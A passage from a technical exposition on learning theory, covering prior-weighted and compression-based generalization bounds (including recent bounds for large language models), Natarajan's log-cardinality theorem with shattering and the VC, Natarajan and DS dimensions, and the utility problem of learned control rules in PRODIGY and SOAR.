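The basic bound treats all solvers alike, but a learner may have reason to expect some more than others. It can express this as a *prior* P, which assigns each solver h a weight P(h) before the examples arrive, with the weights adding up to at most 1.

The proof needs one change. Instead of giving every solver an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, it gives solver h the share P(h)δ. If h has an error above ε, it survives m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). This is within its share when

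m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)).

The shares add up to at most δ. If every solver has weight 1/|F_n|, the formula reduces to the basic bound. The weighted version also works for some infinite spaces, since infinitely many weights can have a finite sum.

It may be reasonable to expect the conditions in the five-operator solver to mention only a few features. Under one prior that favors such conditions, every number of mentioned features from 0 to 20 is equally likely. For a given number, all choices of which features to mention and whether each must be present or absent are also equally likely. If the learner finds a consistent solver in which every condition mentions two features, it needs 1,028 examples instead of 2,258, a reduction of more than half. If every condition mentions 13 features, which is among the worst cases for this prior, it needs 2,392 examples, 6 percent more than 2,258.

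Any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another gives a prior. A solver h with a codeword of L(h) bits can be given the weight P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), and these weights add up to at most 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) equals L(h) ln 2, so the bound depends on the description length of the solver that the learner found. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a theorem of this kind by Blum and Langford to bound the test error of trained models.

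Another version covers learners that make mistakes on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)].

The square root increases the number of examples this version needs. With equal weights for the conjunctions, keeping the last term below 0.05 takes 22,572 examples, ten times as many as when the output is consistent.

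### Why counting parameters fails for neural networks

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. Stored at 32 bits each, they allow 2 to the power of about 4 billion settings. With that many candidate solvers, the basic bound would require about 55 billion solved examples for ε = δ = 0.05. In practice, large networks do well on text that they have not seen, which counting their settings would not lead us to expect.

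The weighted bound can avoid this problem, because training may lead to a network with a much shorter description than its parameter count suggests. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used it to obtain the first non-trivial bounds for the pretraining of large language models. They measured loss in bits per token. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three bits. Guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so any bound above that is useless.

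To get a short description, they started from a random network and let training change it only through a short list of numbers. A random seed was enough to reproduce everything else. After training, they rounded the numbers and compressed the list. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions, because the theorem requires a limit on how large the loss can be.

The bound for the compressed GPT-2 was 12.12 bits. A GPT-2 whose parameters were all trained freely, and only rounded and compressed afterwards, had a bound of 70.76 bits, which is too high to guarantee anything. Yet the freely trained model was much better, with a loss of 4.35 bits on held-out text against 10.53 for the compressed one, which often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

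One reason was that the bound treated each document as a single example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which are far more numerous. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so step 2 of the basic proof doesn't apply. Lotfi and colleagues replaced that step with a theorem about sequences in which each item may depend on those before it.

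A sample of 1.2 trillion tokens made it possible to use longer descriptions. Rounding each parameter of LLaMA 2, a 2023 family of models, to two bits was enough to give a bound of 4.28 bits for the version with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for uniform guessing. These models write fluently, but the guarantee is narrower than the one for documents because it covers only new continuations of the contexts in the sample.

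Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the token-level bound for models whose training makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Such models have about 20 training tokens per parameter. The main quantity in their bound is

(parameters per token) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2.

With three bits per parameter, this is about 0.1. In a typical case, their bound is about 2.6 bits above a training loss of about 2.9 bits, which puts the bound well below the 15.6 bits of uniform guessing. With the full 32 bits per parameter, the largest term alone would be about 17 bits, so the bound would again be useless.

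Even at a few bits per parameter, the description grows in proportion to the size of the network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to train the network instead of listing its parameters. At each step, a student network samples candidate batches of training data from its own predictions. A teacher network that has learned from real text selects one of them, so that the selected batch follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on this batch, and the code records only the batch's position in the list of candidates. Anyone with the student's starting state, the random seed and these positions can repeat the training and recover the same student.

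The code is short when student and teacher largely agree, because a suitable batch then appears early in the list. Its length doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues obtained codes of roughly one bit per parameter. These codes gave better bounds than rounding to four bits, even assuming that rounding did no harm. At the same level of performance, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones, the opposite of what counting parameters would suggest. However, the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the usual way.

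### Describing only what the learner changes

A learner that starts from an existing model needs to describe only the changes to it. The simplest change is a *prompt*, the text that instructs a fixed language model. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᴸ prompts of length L. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that this number is so large that bounds based on counting prompts can be useless, especially with few examples, so it uses more informative priors.

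A rough calculation shows how much a prior can help. For prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 74 percentage points above the training error if all prompts have equal weight. But most of these prompts are gibberish, and a language model can supply a prior that favors sensible ones. If it gives each token of a sensible prompt a probability of about 1/7, the bound for that prompt falls to 32 points above the training error, which is still large.

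Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to the original setting of problem solving. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The model learned from automatic checks of its answers rather than from a teacher's solutions. They first trained a version with many adjustable numbers, then trained a version with far fewer to imitate it, and finally rounded each of those numbers to one of five values.

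The accuracy guaranteed with 95 percent confidence was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. In the three domains other than database queries, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points with roughly 440,000 to 500,000 training problems. By the formula, a penalty of that size corresponds to roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, or about a kilobyte, for everything the model learned in a domain.

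The description can leave out the original model only if the training problems did not influence that model, because it is part of the prior. The mathematics problems came from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so it may have learned from some of them. If it did, the proof does not cover the result.

A simpler way to find out how well a finished solver works is to test it on new problems. The solver is already fixed, so the error bound doesn't have to cover the other candidates. With 1,000 new problems and 95 percent confidence, the solver's true error is at most 4 percentage points above its measured error, however long its description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) confirms this for language models adapted to evaluate text. Adaptations that performed similarly had similar test-based bounds, even when their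 descriptions differed in length by a factor of 1,000, while compression-based bounds were tighter for the shorter ones. But testing is only possible after training, whereas the log-cardinality of a hypothesis space can be used to calculate a sufficient number of examples before the learner has seen any.

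## Why polynomially many examples require polynomial log-cardinality

A small log-cardinality is enough for learning from few examples. Natarajan (1989), in *On Learning Sets and Functions*, proved that when the inputs and outputs are bit strings of limited length, no learner can succeed with few examples in a much larger space.

Let F be a set of functions from bit strings to bit strings. Let F_n be the set of functions in F restricted to inputs of at most n bits, with outputs longer than n bits cut to their first n bits. Natarajan proved that F is learnable from polynomially many examples, under every distribution, if and only if log₂ |F_n| is at most polynomial in n. Learnable here means that the same number of examples suffices for every target in F.

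The "if" half follows from the bound for consistent solvers. The "only if" half applies to every learner, even one with unlimited computing time, because the obstacle is missing information. Its proof finds many inputs whose answers are independent, then shows that a learner can only guess the answers it has not seen.

### Large spaces shatter large sets

When the answers are yes or no, F *shatters* a set of inputs if every combination of answers on the set comes from some function in F, so the answers on part of a shattered set give no information about the answers on the rest.

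Natarajan's example is the space of conjunctions that require some of n features to be present and ignore the others. With four features there are 16 such conjunctions, so the log-cardinality is 4. These conjunctions shatter the four inputs 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, each of which lacks one feature. For example, the conjunction that requires the second and fourth features accepts only 0111 and 1101 of these inputs.

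The *shattering lemma* states that if F_n has log-cardinality d, it shatters some set of at least d/(n + 2) inputs and no set of more than d. The upper limit holds because shattering s inputs takes 2ˢ different functions. The lower limit comes from an inequality. If H is a set of yes/no functions on N inputs, and the largest set that H shatters has s inputs, then |H| ≤ (N + 1)ˢ. The proof is by induction on N:

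1. Set aside one input x and group the functions by their answers on the other N − 1 inputs. Each group has one or two members, and two functions in the same group differ only at x.
2. Take one function from each group. These functions all differ on the other N − 1 inputs and shatter at most s of them, so by induction there are at most Nˢ.
3. Now take the leftover functions, one from each group of two. If they shatter a set T, then H shatters T together with x, because each leftover function has a partner with the opposite answer at x. T therefore has at most s − 1 inputs, and there are at most Nˢ⁻¹ leftover functions.
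4. The total is at most Nˢ + Nˢ⁻¹ = Nˢ⁻¹(N + 1), which is at most (N + 1)ˢ.

There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits, so d ≤ (n + 1)s. Natarajan rounds slightly more loosely, which gives n + 2 in place of n + 1.

For the four-feature conjunctions, the lemma guarantees a shattered set of only one input, although they shatter a set of four. The lemma is almost exact for other spaces, such as *thresholds* on n-bit numbers, which are functions that accept every number from some t upwards and reject every number below it. There are 2ⁿ + 1 thresholds, so the log-cardinality is about n, but they shatter only single inputs, because no threshold accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. The factor of about n therefore reflects a real difference between spaces, and a better proof could not remove it.

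When the outputs are strings, F shatters a set if each input in the set can be assigned two different answers so that F contains a function for every way of choosing between them. The lemma then guarantees a shattered set of at least d/(3n + 3) inputs. The proof is similar, but functions that agree on the other inputs may now give any of K answers at x, so the leftover functions need a separate group for each pair of answers. There are fewer than K² pairs, so the inequality becomes |H| ≤ Nˢ K²ˢ. Both N and K are less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, which gives d ≤ (3n + 3)s.

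### Unseen answers are guesses

Suppose F shatters a set S of s inputs. The teacher picks one of the 2ˢ combinations of alternative answers at random, and the examples come from the uniform distribution on S. The argument, which Natarajan sets out in full in *Some Results on Learning*, pairs off the possible targets:

1. After at most s/2 examples, at least half of S is still unseen.
2. Pair each target with the one that gives the same answers on the seen inputs and the other alternative on every unseen input. The learner receives the same data for both, so it outputs the same program.
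3. On each unseen input, this program is wrong for at least one of the two targets. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 1/2, and one of them is at least 1/4.
4. If ε is below 1/4, the learner fails for at least half of the targets, whatever sample it receives. So for some target it fails with probability at least 1/2.

A learner with ε < 1/4 and δ < 1/2 therefore needs more than s/2 examples. By the lemma, s is at least d/(3n + 3), so if the log-cardinality grows faster than every polynomial, the number of examples does too.

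The table of first moves with 20 yes/no features shatters all 1,048,576 states, since each entry is independent. Any learner needs more than 524,288 examples to learn it, and more than 549 billion with 40 features. The inequality alone, without information about the table's structure, would guarantee a shattered set of only about 98,800 states for 20 features.

A different distribution shows that the number of examples must also grow in proportion to 1/ε. For ε up to 1/8, it gives one input in S probability 1 − 8ε and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the others. When ε is small, most draws therefore repeat the same uninformative input. With at most (s − 1)/(32ε) examples, at least half of the other inputs remain unseen with probability at least 1/2. These unseen inputs have total probability at least 4ε, so the learner has error at least 2ε for one target in each pair. Overall, it fails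 with probability at least 1/4, so this many examples cannot achieve any δ below 1/4.

The number of examples must therefore grow at least as fast as s/ε, while the bound for consistent solvers grows as d/ε. Since s is at least d divided by about n, the log-cardinality determines the number of examples up to a constant and a factor of about n.

### Solvers that return operator sequences

For problem solvers, Tadepalli and Natarajan prove only that polynomial log-cardinality is sufficient for learning from polynomially many examples. Neither their joint work nor Natarajan's solo work states a converse for solution sequences, but one follows, under some conditions, from the inequality for string-valued functions.

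Suppose a domain has k operators, with k at least 2, and solutions have at most L steps. Counting the report that no solution was found, there are at most 2kᴸ possible answers. With this value for K, the inequality becomes

log₂ |F_n| ≤ s(n + 3 + 2L log₂ k).

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strings of at most n bits. As a check, replacing the 1 + L log₂ k bits of an operator sequence with n + 1 bits gives Natarajan's factor of 3n + 3.

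For n = 20, five operators and solutions of up to ten steps, the factor is about 69, so a space with a log-cardinality of a million bits would shatter more than 14,400 problems. If L is polynomial in n, dividing a super-polynomial log-cardinality by this factor still gives a super-polynomial number of shattered problems.

The equivalence can fail if solutions can be exponentially long. Suppose a domain has two operators, and every sequence of 2ⁿ steps leads to a goal state. For each such sequence, let F contain one solver that outputs it for every problem. The log-cardinality of F is 2ⁿ, but a single solved example identifies the solver. Natarajan's theorem avoids this case by cutting outputs to n bits.

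The converse also depends on what counts as an error. Tadepalli and Natarajan do not count errors on problems that the teacher fails to solve. Suppose that a single operator solves every problem in one step and that, for each set of problems, F contains a solver that applies the operator to problems in the set and fails on all others. The log-cardinality is again exponential, and F shatters every set of problems. But a learner that always applies the operator makes no errors and needs no examples. The lower bound therefore holds only if both alternatives for each shattered problem are solutions, which is guaranteed if every solver in F solves every problem.

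Even then, the lower bound is on the examples needed to match the teacher, not to solve problems. If two operators each solve every problem and F contains every way of choosing between them, the learner needs exponentially many examples to predict the teacher's choices. Under the earlier definition without a hypothesis space, it needs no examples because it can use either operator.

### Infinite spaces

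Counting gives no bound for an infinite hypothesis space, but some infinite spaces are easy to learn, such as thresholds on the real line. The learner can place its threshold at the smallest number labelled yes, or always answer no if there is none. Its error exceeds ε only if no example falls in a region of probability ε just above the true threshold. So (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough, or 60 for ε = δ = 0.05. For thresholds on 64-bit numbers, 60 examples are still enough, while counting gives a bound of about 950.

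The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* of a space of yes/no functions is the size of the largest set that the space shatters. It is 1 for thresholds, both on the real line and on n-bit numbers. For yes/no answers, the best learner needs a number of examples within a constant factor of (VC dimension + log 1/δ)/ε.

Infinitely many parameter settings can produce only finitely many functions. In a *linear threshold network*, each unit switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Natarajan uses a result that real-valued weights in such a network can be replaced by integers without changing its output on bit strings. For a network of 100 units, this limits the log-cardinality to about 6.6 million bits. Counting functions therefore still works for these networks on bit strings, but it fails when the inputs are real numbers.

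When there are more than two possible answers, the *Natarajan dimension* replaces the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that can each be given two different candidate answers so that, however we pick one candidate for each input, some function in F gives all the picked answers. F is learnable only if this dimension is finite, and a finite dimension is also sufficient when the number of possible answers is finite.

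A solver might score each operator by a weighted sum of the state's features and apply the operator with the highest score. With real-valued features and weights, there are infinitely many such rules, but *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) proves that for n features and k choices, both at least 3, their Natarajan dimension is n(k − 1) − 1 if no two choices have the same weights. For 20 features and five operators, the dimension is 79. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* uses the same dimension for next-token rules, which also choose from a finite set.

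#### When one answer names the function

With unlimited answers, fitting the examples may no longer be enough. Natarajan illustrates this with a family of functions f_a, one for each natural number a. The value f_a(x) is a if the x-th binary digit of a is 1, and 0 otherwise. Since 5 is 101 in binary, f₅ is 5 at x = 1 and x = 3, and 0 everywhere else.

A single non-zero answer identifies the function, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. A good learner outputs f_y as soon as it sees a non-zero answer y. If it sees only zeros, it outputs f₀, which always answers 0. Again (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough. But if the target is f₀, a learner that picks an arbitrary consistent function might choose a number a with zeros at the digits it has seen and ones at very many others, and be wrong on almost every new input.

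This family does not contradict the theorem for bit strings. When outputs are cut to n bits, a non-zero answer reveals only the first n digits of a, which may have around 2ⁿ digits that matter. The other digits can vary freely, so F_n shatters nearly all inputs. The original family is easy to learn because one answer can contain unlimited information, as with the exponentially long solution sequences.

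#### The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension

Natarajan and Tadepalli reported in 1988 that a finite Natarajan dimension was also sufficient for learnability when the number of answers is unlimited. Natarajan later found that the proof was wrong and restated the claim as a conjecture. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, disproved it by constructing a space that has Natarajan dimension 1 but is not learnable.

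They also proved that the right measure is the *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension*, which Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed in 2014. The DS dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which F produces a *pseudo-cube*. A pseudo-cube on d inputs is a finite, non-empty set of answer patterns in which, for every pattern and every input, the set contains another pattern that differs at that input alone.

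For two inputs, *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) gives an example with six patterns:

(1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4), (5, 6), (1, 6).

If the first answer is 1, the second may be 2 or 6. If the first is 3, the second may be 2 or 4. Either answer leaves two possibilities for the other, but which two depends on that answer. This set has DS dimension 2 but Natarajan dimension only 1, because the Natarajan dimension requires the same two alternatives at an input whatever the answers elsewhere.

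The changing alternatives are just as hard for a learner. If a learner sees every answer in a random pattern from a pseudo-cube except one at a random position, at least two possibilities remain for the missing answer, so any rule for guessing it is wrong at least half the time on average. Brukhim and colleagues used a construction from topology to build pseudo-cubes on any number of inputs while keeping the Natarajan dimension at 1. Their space is unlearnable because it contains arbitrarily large pseudo-cubes, which requires an unlimited number of possible answers.

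*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proved that the number of examples needed is (DS dimension + log 1/δ)/ε, up to a constant factor. Earlier upper bounds were larger by a factor of about the square root of the DS dimension. The learner that achieves the new bound takes a majority vote among several predictors, each trained on a different part of the sample. The resulting predictor need not be a solver in F, and the bound doesn't limit its running time.

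For solvers, the choice of dimension depends on what the learner predicts. If it predicts the next operator, there are only k possible answers, so the Natarajan dimension is enough to decide whether the hypothesis space is learnable. The DS dimension is required when the learner predicts whole solution sequences with no length limit, because there are then infinitely many possible answers.

The inequality in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* implies that the log-cardinality of a space of solvers is at most its DS dimension times n + 2 + L log₂ k. In the earlier example with five operators and ten steps, using the DS dimension lowers the factor from about 69 to about 45.

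### Why background information does not help enough

A teacher can also explain theory, as in a geometry course, where students learn some theorems before they see worked examples. Similarly, the *explanation-based* learning programs of the 1980s received a theory of the domain along with the examples. In *Two New Frameworks for Learning*, Natarajan reports a widespread belief among AI researchers that such programs could learn efficiently in domains of intractably high dimension, and proves that they can't if efficiency is measured by the amount of information they need.

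In Natarajan's model, the teacher first gives the learner a string of background information about the target, then random examples. The string may depend on the target in any way, but the learner may read only polynomially many bits of it. Even with this help, F is learnable from polynomially many examples if and only if its log-cardinality is polynomial.

The proof is a counting argument. There are fewer than 2ˡ⁺¹ strings of at most l bits. Each string leaves a group of functions that are still possible, and together the groups must cover F_n. If every group had log-cardinality at most d′, F_n could contain at most 2ˡ⁺¹ × 2ᵈ′ functions. So at least one group has log-cardinality at least log₂ |F_n| − l − 1. For example, the set of all yes/no functions on 20-bit inputs has log-cardinality 1,048,576, so with hints of at most 1,000 bits, some group still has log-cardinality at least 1,047,575.

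The specification of a problem domain is background information of this kind, since the learner receives it before any examples. A general-purpose learner may therefore search a different, smaller hypothesis space in each domain. But if short specifications are enough to narrow a combined space to learnable subsets, the log-cardinality of the combined space must already be polynomial.

Background information can still be very useful within these limits. When ε = 0.01, one bit that halves the number of candidates lowers the bound for consistent solvers by about 69 examples. It can take many random examples to rule out an unlikely error, whereas a statement from the teacher can rule it out directly. Examples may also be much harder to obtain than statements.

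The larger benefit is in computing time. Natarajan's example is the space of functions that output yes if at least k of a chosen set of variables are true. Its log-cardinality is polynomial, but Kearns and colleagues had shown that no polynomial-time learner can find a good function in this space from examples alone, unless randomised programs can solve NP-hard problems quickly. The task is trivial if the teacher states the set and k. Natarajan looked for cases in which a hint much shorter than the full answer saves computing time, but made little progress.

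### Known distributions, simple targets and chosen questions

The theorem requires a single number of examples to work for every distribution. For one fixed distribution, a much larger space may be learnable. For example, the class of all yes/no functions on the positive integers has infinite VC dimension, but it is learnable when each integer x appears with probability 2⁻ˣ. The first five integers make up 31/32 of the probability, so a learner that knows their answers has an error of at most 1/32. A sample of 96 examples includes all five with probability at least 95 percent.

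For a fixed distribution, learnability depends on the size of a *cover*, a set of functions such that every function in F is close to one of them. In this example, 32 functions are enough, one for each combination of answers on the first five integers. Natarajan adapts a theorem by Benedek and Itai to show that, under a fixed distribution, a space of bounded real-valued functions is learnable to within any given average squared distance exactly when it has a finite cover at every level of accuracy.

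Telling the learner the distribution does not help by itself. In the lower-bound proof, the learner may know the shattered set, the distribution and both alternatives for every input, and it still has to guess. A fixed distribution helps only if it makes most differences between functions unimportant. Even under the uniform distribution, arbitrary functions on n-bit inputs cannot be learned from polynomially many examples.

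The number of examples must also be the same for every target. The weighted bound lets this number vary with the target, so a learner can use a very large space and still learn its simple members from few examples. The theorem still applies to the space as a whole, because most of its members have no short description.

Letting the learner choose its own questions does not make spaces of super-polynomial log-cardinality learnable. If each answer has at most b bits, the learner can reach at most 2ᵇᵐ different conclusions after m answers, and each conclusion is accurate for only a small share of the 2ˢ targets on a shattered set of size s. For ε = 0.05, the learner therefore needs at least about 0.71s/b answers, however well it chooses the questions. When the learner poses problems to a teacher, each solution contains at most about L log₂ k bits, so polynomially many solutions of polynomial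 length still provide too little information.

Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, proved a similar result for arbitrary spaces of yes/no functions. A space is learnable only if its VC dimension is finite, even when the learner knows the distribution and may ask any yes/no question about the target.

Within learnable spaces, choosing questions can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. To find a threshold on 64-bit numbers, a learner can repeatedly ask about the middle of the remaining range and identify the threshold exactly after about 65 questions. With random examples, it needs about 3,000 to reach an error of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives efficient question-based methods for several families, including the regular languages, the sets of strings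 that finite automata can recognise.

Valiant's original learner saw only positive examples and was never allowed to accept a negative case, but it could ask about inputs of its choice. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) proved that some spaces are learnable in this setting only because the learner can ask these questions. Even there, the VC dimension must be polynomial in n, so on n-bit inputs the log-cardinality must be polynomial too.

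## What keeps a learned solver fast

The log-cardinality of a hypothesis space determines how many examples a learner needs, but not how fast the learned solver runs. The first theorem of Tadepalli and Natarajan therefore requires both a polynomial log-cardinality and polynomial-time solvers, and either condition can hold without the other:

| | Polynomial log-cardinality | Exponential log-cardinality |
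|---|---|---|
| **Fast solvers** | circuits of polynomial size | tables of first moves |
| **Slow solvers** | breadth-first search alone | breadth-first searches with a separate tie-breaking rule for every state |

A table of first moves takes exponentially many examples to learn, but it is fast to use because finding the entry for an n-bit state takes about n steps and each problem uses few entries.

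If a hypothesis space contains only breadth-first search with a fixed order of operators, its log-cardinality is log₂ 1 = 0, and the learner can output this solver without seeing any examples. The solver matches its teacher on every problem, but it takes exponential time in most domains of interest.

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. A gate can combine its two bits in 16 ways, and in a circuit with n inputs and s gates, it has at most (n + s)² possible pairs of inputs. The log-cardinality is therefore at most s(4 + 2 log₂(n + s)), plus a few bits to say which gates give the output. With 20 features, 100 gates and three output bits to name one of five operators, this comes to about 1,800 bits. For ε = δ = 0.05, about 25,000 examples are enough, and each decision takes 100 gate operations. So circuits of polynomial size meet both conditions, although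 finding one that fits the examples may still be hard.

Every solver in the theorem's hypothesis space is already fast by Tadepalli and Natarajan's standard, so the learner searches for one that matches the teacher rather than for the fastest one.

### A fixed interpreter with learned control knowledge

In the usual design, a fixed *interpreter* runs the same loop for every candidate solver, and the learned *control knowledge* determines which operator, or which stored sequence of operators, to apply in the current state. With one control rule per operator, the loop is:

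1. Run the goal test. If the state is solved, output the list of operators applied so far.
2. Go through the operators in a fixed order and pick the first whose rule covers the current state. If there is none, report failure.
3. Apply this operator, add it to the list and return to step 1.

If there are k operators, checking each operator's rule takes time c, and the goal test and each operator take at most time t, then a solution of L steps takes about L(kc + 2t). For the integration program's 39 operators, a ten-step solution requires at most 390 rule checks and ten operator applications, whereas a brute-force search would have to consider quadrillions of sequences.

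For a given t, this running time is polynomial only if the rules are quick to check, the interpreter never has to backtrack, and the number of steps is limited.

Choosing a single operator in each state matters most when solutions are long. Suppose the rules narrow 39 operators down to two in each state, and the solver has to try both. A ten-step problem then has 1,024 possible sequences, far fewer than brute force would try. But a fifty-step problem has about 10¹⁵, so the solver's running time still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

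The limit on steps matters when the control knowledge contains a mistake. The interpreter's choice depends only on the current state, so if it returns to a state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. It may also pass through exponentially many states before it repeats one. The interpreter loop Tadepalli and Natarajan print has no step limit, but their learner receives the maximum solution length L as an input and could make the solver stop after L steps. This would never lose a correct answer, because a solver that matches the teacher's solution finishes within L steps.

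### Learned rules can slow a solver down

In PRODIGY, a planner from the 1980s, learned rules guided a search instead of replacing it. The planner had to check its rules repeatedly as it searched, including rules that did not apply. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state that such knowledge is worthwhile only if its total benefits exceed the total time spent checking whether it applies. For example, if a check takes a millisecond, checking a rule at each of 10,000 states adds ten seconds per problem. If the rule saves 200 seconds on one problem in fifty, the average saving is four seconds per problem, so the solver is faster without it.

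The risk that learning makes a solver slower became known as the *utility problem*, largely through Steven Minton's experiments with PRODIGY. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, measured how serious it could be. They compared the planner without learning, PRODIGY/EBL (the planner with its original method for learning rules) and COMPOSER, their own method for deciding which of the proposed rules to keep. After training on 100 problems, the planner took the following times, in seconds, to solve 100 new ones:

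| Domain | No learning | PRODIGY/EBL | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | 2,323 | 622 | 382 |
| AB-WORLD | 266 | 311 | 210 |
| BIN-WORLD | 346 | 6,020 | 346 |

In BIN-WORLD, PRODIGY/EBL learned only two rules on average, yet they made the planner 17 times slower. COMPOSER adopted no rules there. Gratch and DeJong chose AB-WORLD and BIN-WORLD because PRODIGY/EBL was already known to do badly in them, so the table doesn't show how common such slowdowns were. They blame two shortcuts in PRODIGY/EBL, which estimated a rule's savings from a single problem and ignored how rules affect one another.

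One proposed remedy was to select rules by their form. Oren Etzioni's *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* argues that PRODIGY/EBL succeeds when it can find nonrecursive explanations, in which proving a subgoal never depends on another instance of the same subgoal. Rules from such explanations tend to be short and quick to check. Gratch and DeJong tested a version of PRODIGY/EBL that kept every nonrecursive rule and no others. It took 462 seconds in AB-WORLD and 6,305 seconds in BIN-WORLD, in both cases longer than solving the problems without learning.

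Tadepalli and Natarajan note that the utility problem has no general solution. Tadepalli argued in 1991 that the best response is to restrict the learner's output to forms that suit the domain. The interpreter design does this. An extra control rule adds at most one check per state, so it can't multiply the number of paths the solver explores.

### Rules that are expensive to check

A single learned rule can slow a solver down. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, studied the rules, or chunks, that SOAR learned. In a magic-square puzzle, learning cut the number of actions by a factor of 6.6 but made each action about 25 times slower, so the whole task took four times as long. In a set of logic problems, by contrast, learning made SOAR ten times faster. Only four of several dozen SOAR tasks had chunks this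 slow to use.

The time went into matching, the process of checking whether a rule's conditions fit the current state. SOAR's matcher looked for every possible way to fit them. Tambe and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a program that finds its way across a grid, where each point has four neighbours. After finding a path of length four, SOAR learned a rule of roughly this form:

*If the current point x is connected to y, y to z, z to w, and w to the destination d, move to y.*

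To match the rule's conditions, SOAR searched exhaustively, trying all four neighbours of x, then all four neighbours of each of those, and so on. This produced 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. The original search needed only 16 because it had guidance on which way to go.

Rules of this kind can describe any pattern of connections, so matching them can require finding one network inside another, which is NP-hard. Better engineering helps only partly. When Tambe and colleagues put the conditions in the best order, time per action in the four slow tasks fell by a factor of two to three, but finding that order could take an hour for one rule.

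One way to keep SOAR's learned rules fast is to restrict the language in which rules and states are written, so that each attribute of an object has only one value. A grid point's four neighbours must then be listed under separate attributes, "up", "down", "left" and "right", instead of under the single attribute "connected". The learned rule describes a specific route, such as up, right, up, right. The matcher has only one candidate to try at each condition, so matching time is linear in the number of conditions.

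The restricted rules are less general. With the start fixed, paths of length p can end at (p + 1)² different points, and each needs its own rule. The total cost is still much lower for long paths:

| Path length | Partial matches with one general rule | Restricted rules needed | Partial matches with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,398,100 | 121 | 1,210 |

The same trade-off appeared in the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. SOAR learned 11 chunks in the original language, and its time rose from 28.7 seconds before learning to 34.6 seconds after. In the restricted language it needed 86 chunks to cover the same situations but took only 8.9 seconds. Tambe and colleagues got those 86 chunks by running extra, hand-picked training problems. A learner that depended on random problems might need many more examples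 to find them all.

*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* considers a weaker requirement, that using a rule should never take more computation than the problem solving that produced it. The general grid rule doesn't meet this requirement because it omits the guidance that kept the original search short. If the learner includes this guidance in the rule's conditions, the matcher can follow just the path the search took.

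#### Limiting the number of parameters

The grid rule is *parameterized*, meaning that it contains variables such as x and y. Parameters let one rule apply to many objects and to problems of any size. But if a state contains N objects and a rule has p parameters, there are Nᵖ ways to fill them in. With 20 objects, two parameters give 400 combinations and ten give about 10¹³.

If p can grow with the problem, even checking whether a rule applies is NP-complete in general. For example, a rule might require p people who all know one another. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm when p is unlimited. If p is at most some constant, trying all Nᵖ combinations takes time polynomial in N.

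Tadepalli and Natarajan suggest such a constant limit for extending their theory to parameterized rules. An alternative is to limit how the parameters depend on one another. In the restricted grid language, a rule can have any number of parameters because each one's value determines the next. Tadepalli and Natarajan's integration program has a single parameter, the place to apply the operator. An expression of n symbols has at most about n such places, and the program goes through them in a fixed order.

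### One redundant rule can make search exponential

Subramanian and Hunter (1992), in *Measuring Utility and the Design of Provably Good EBL Algorithms*, studied programs that prove statements by applying logical rules backwards, from the goal to known facts. They proved that adding one redundant rule can increase the total running time exponentially, even if the rule takes only constant time to check.

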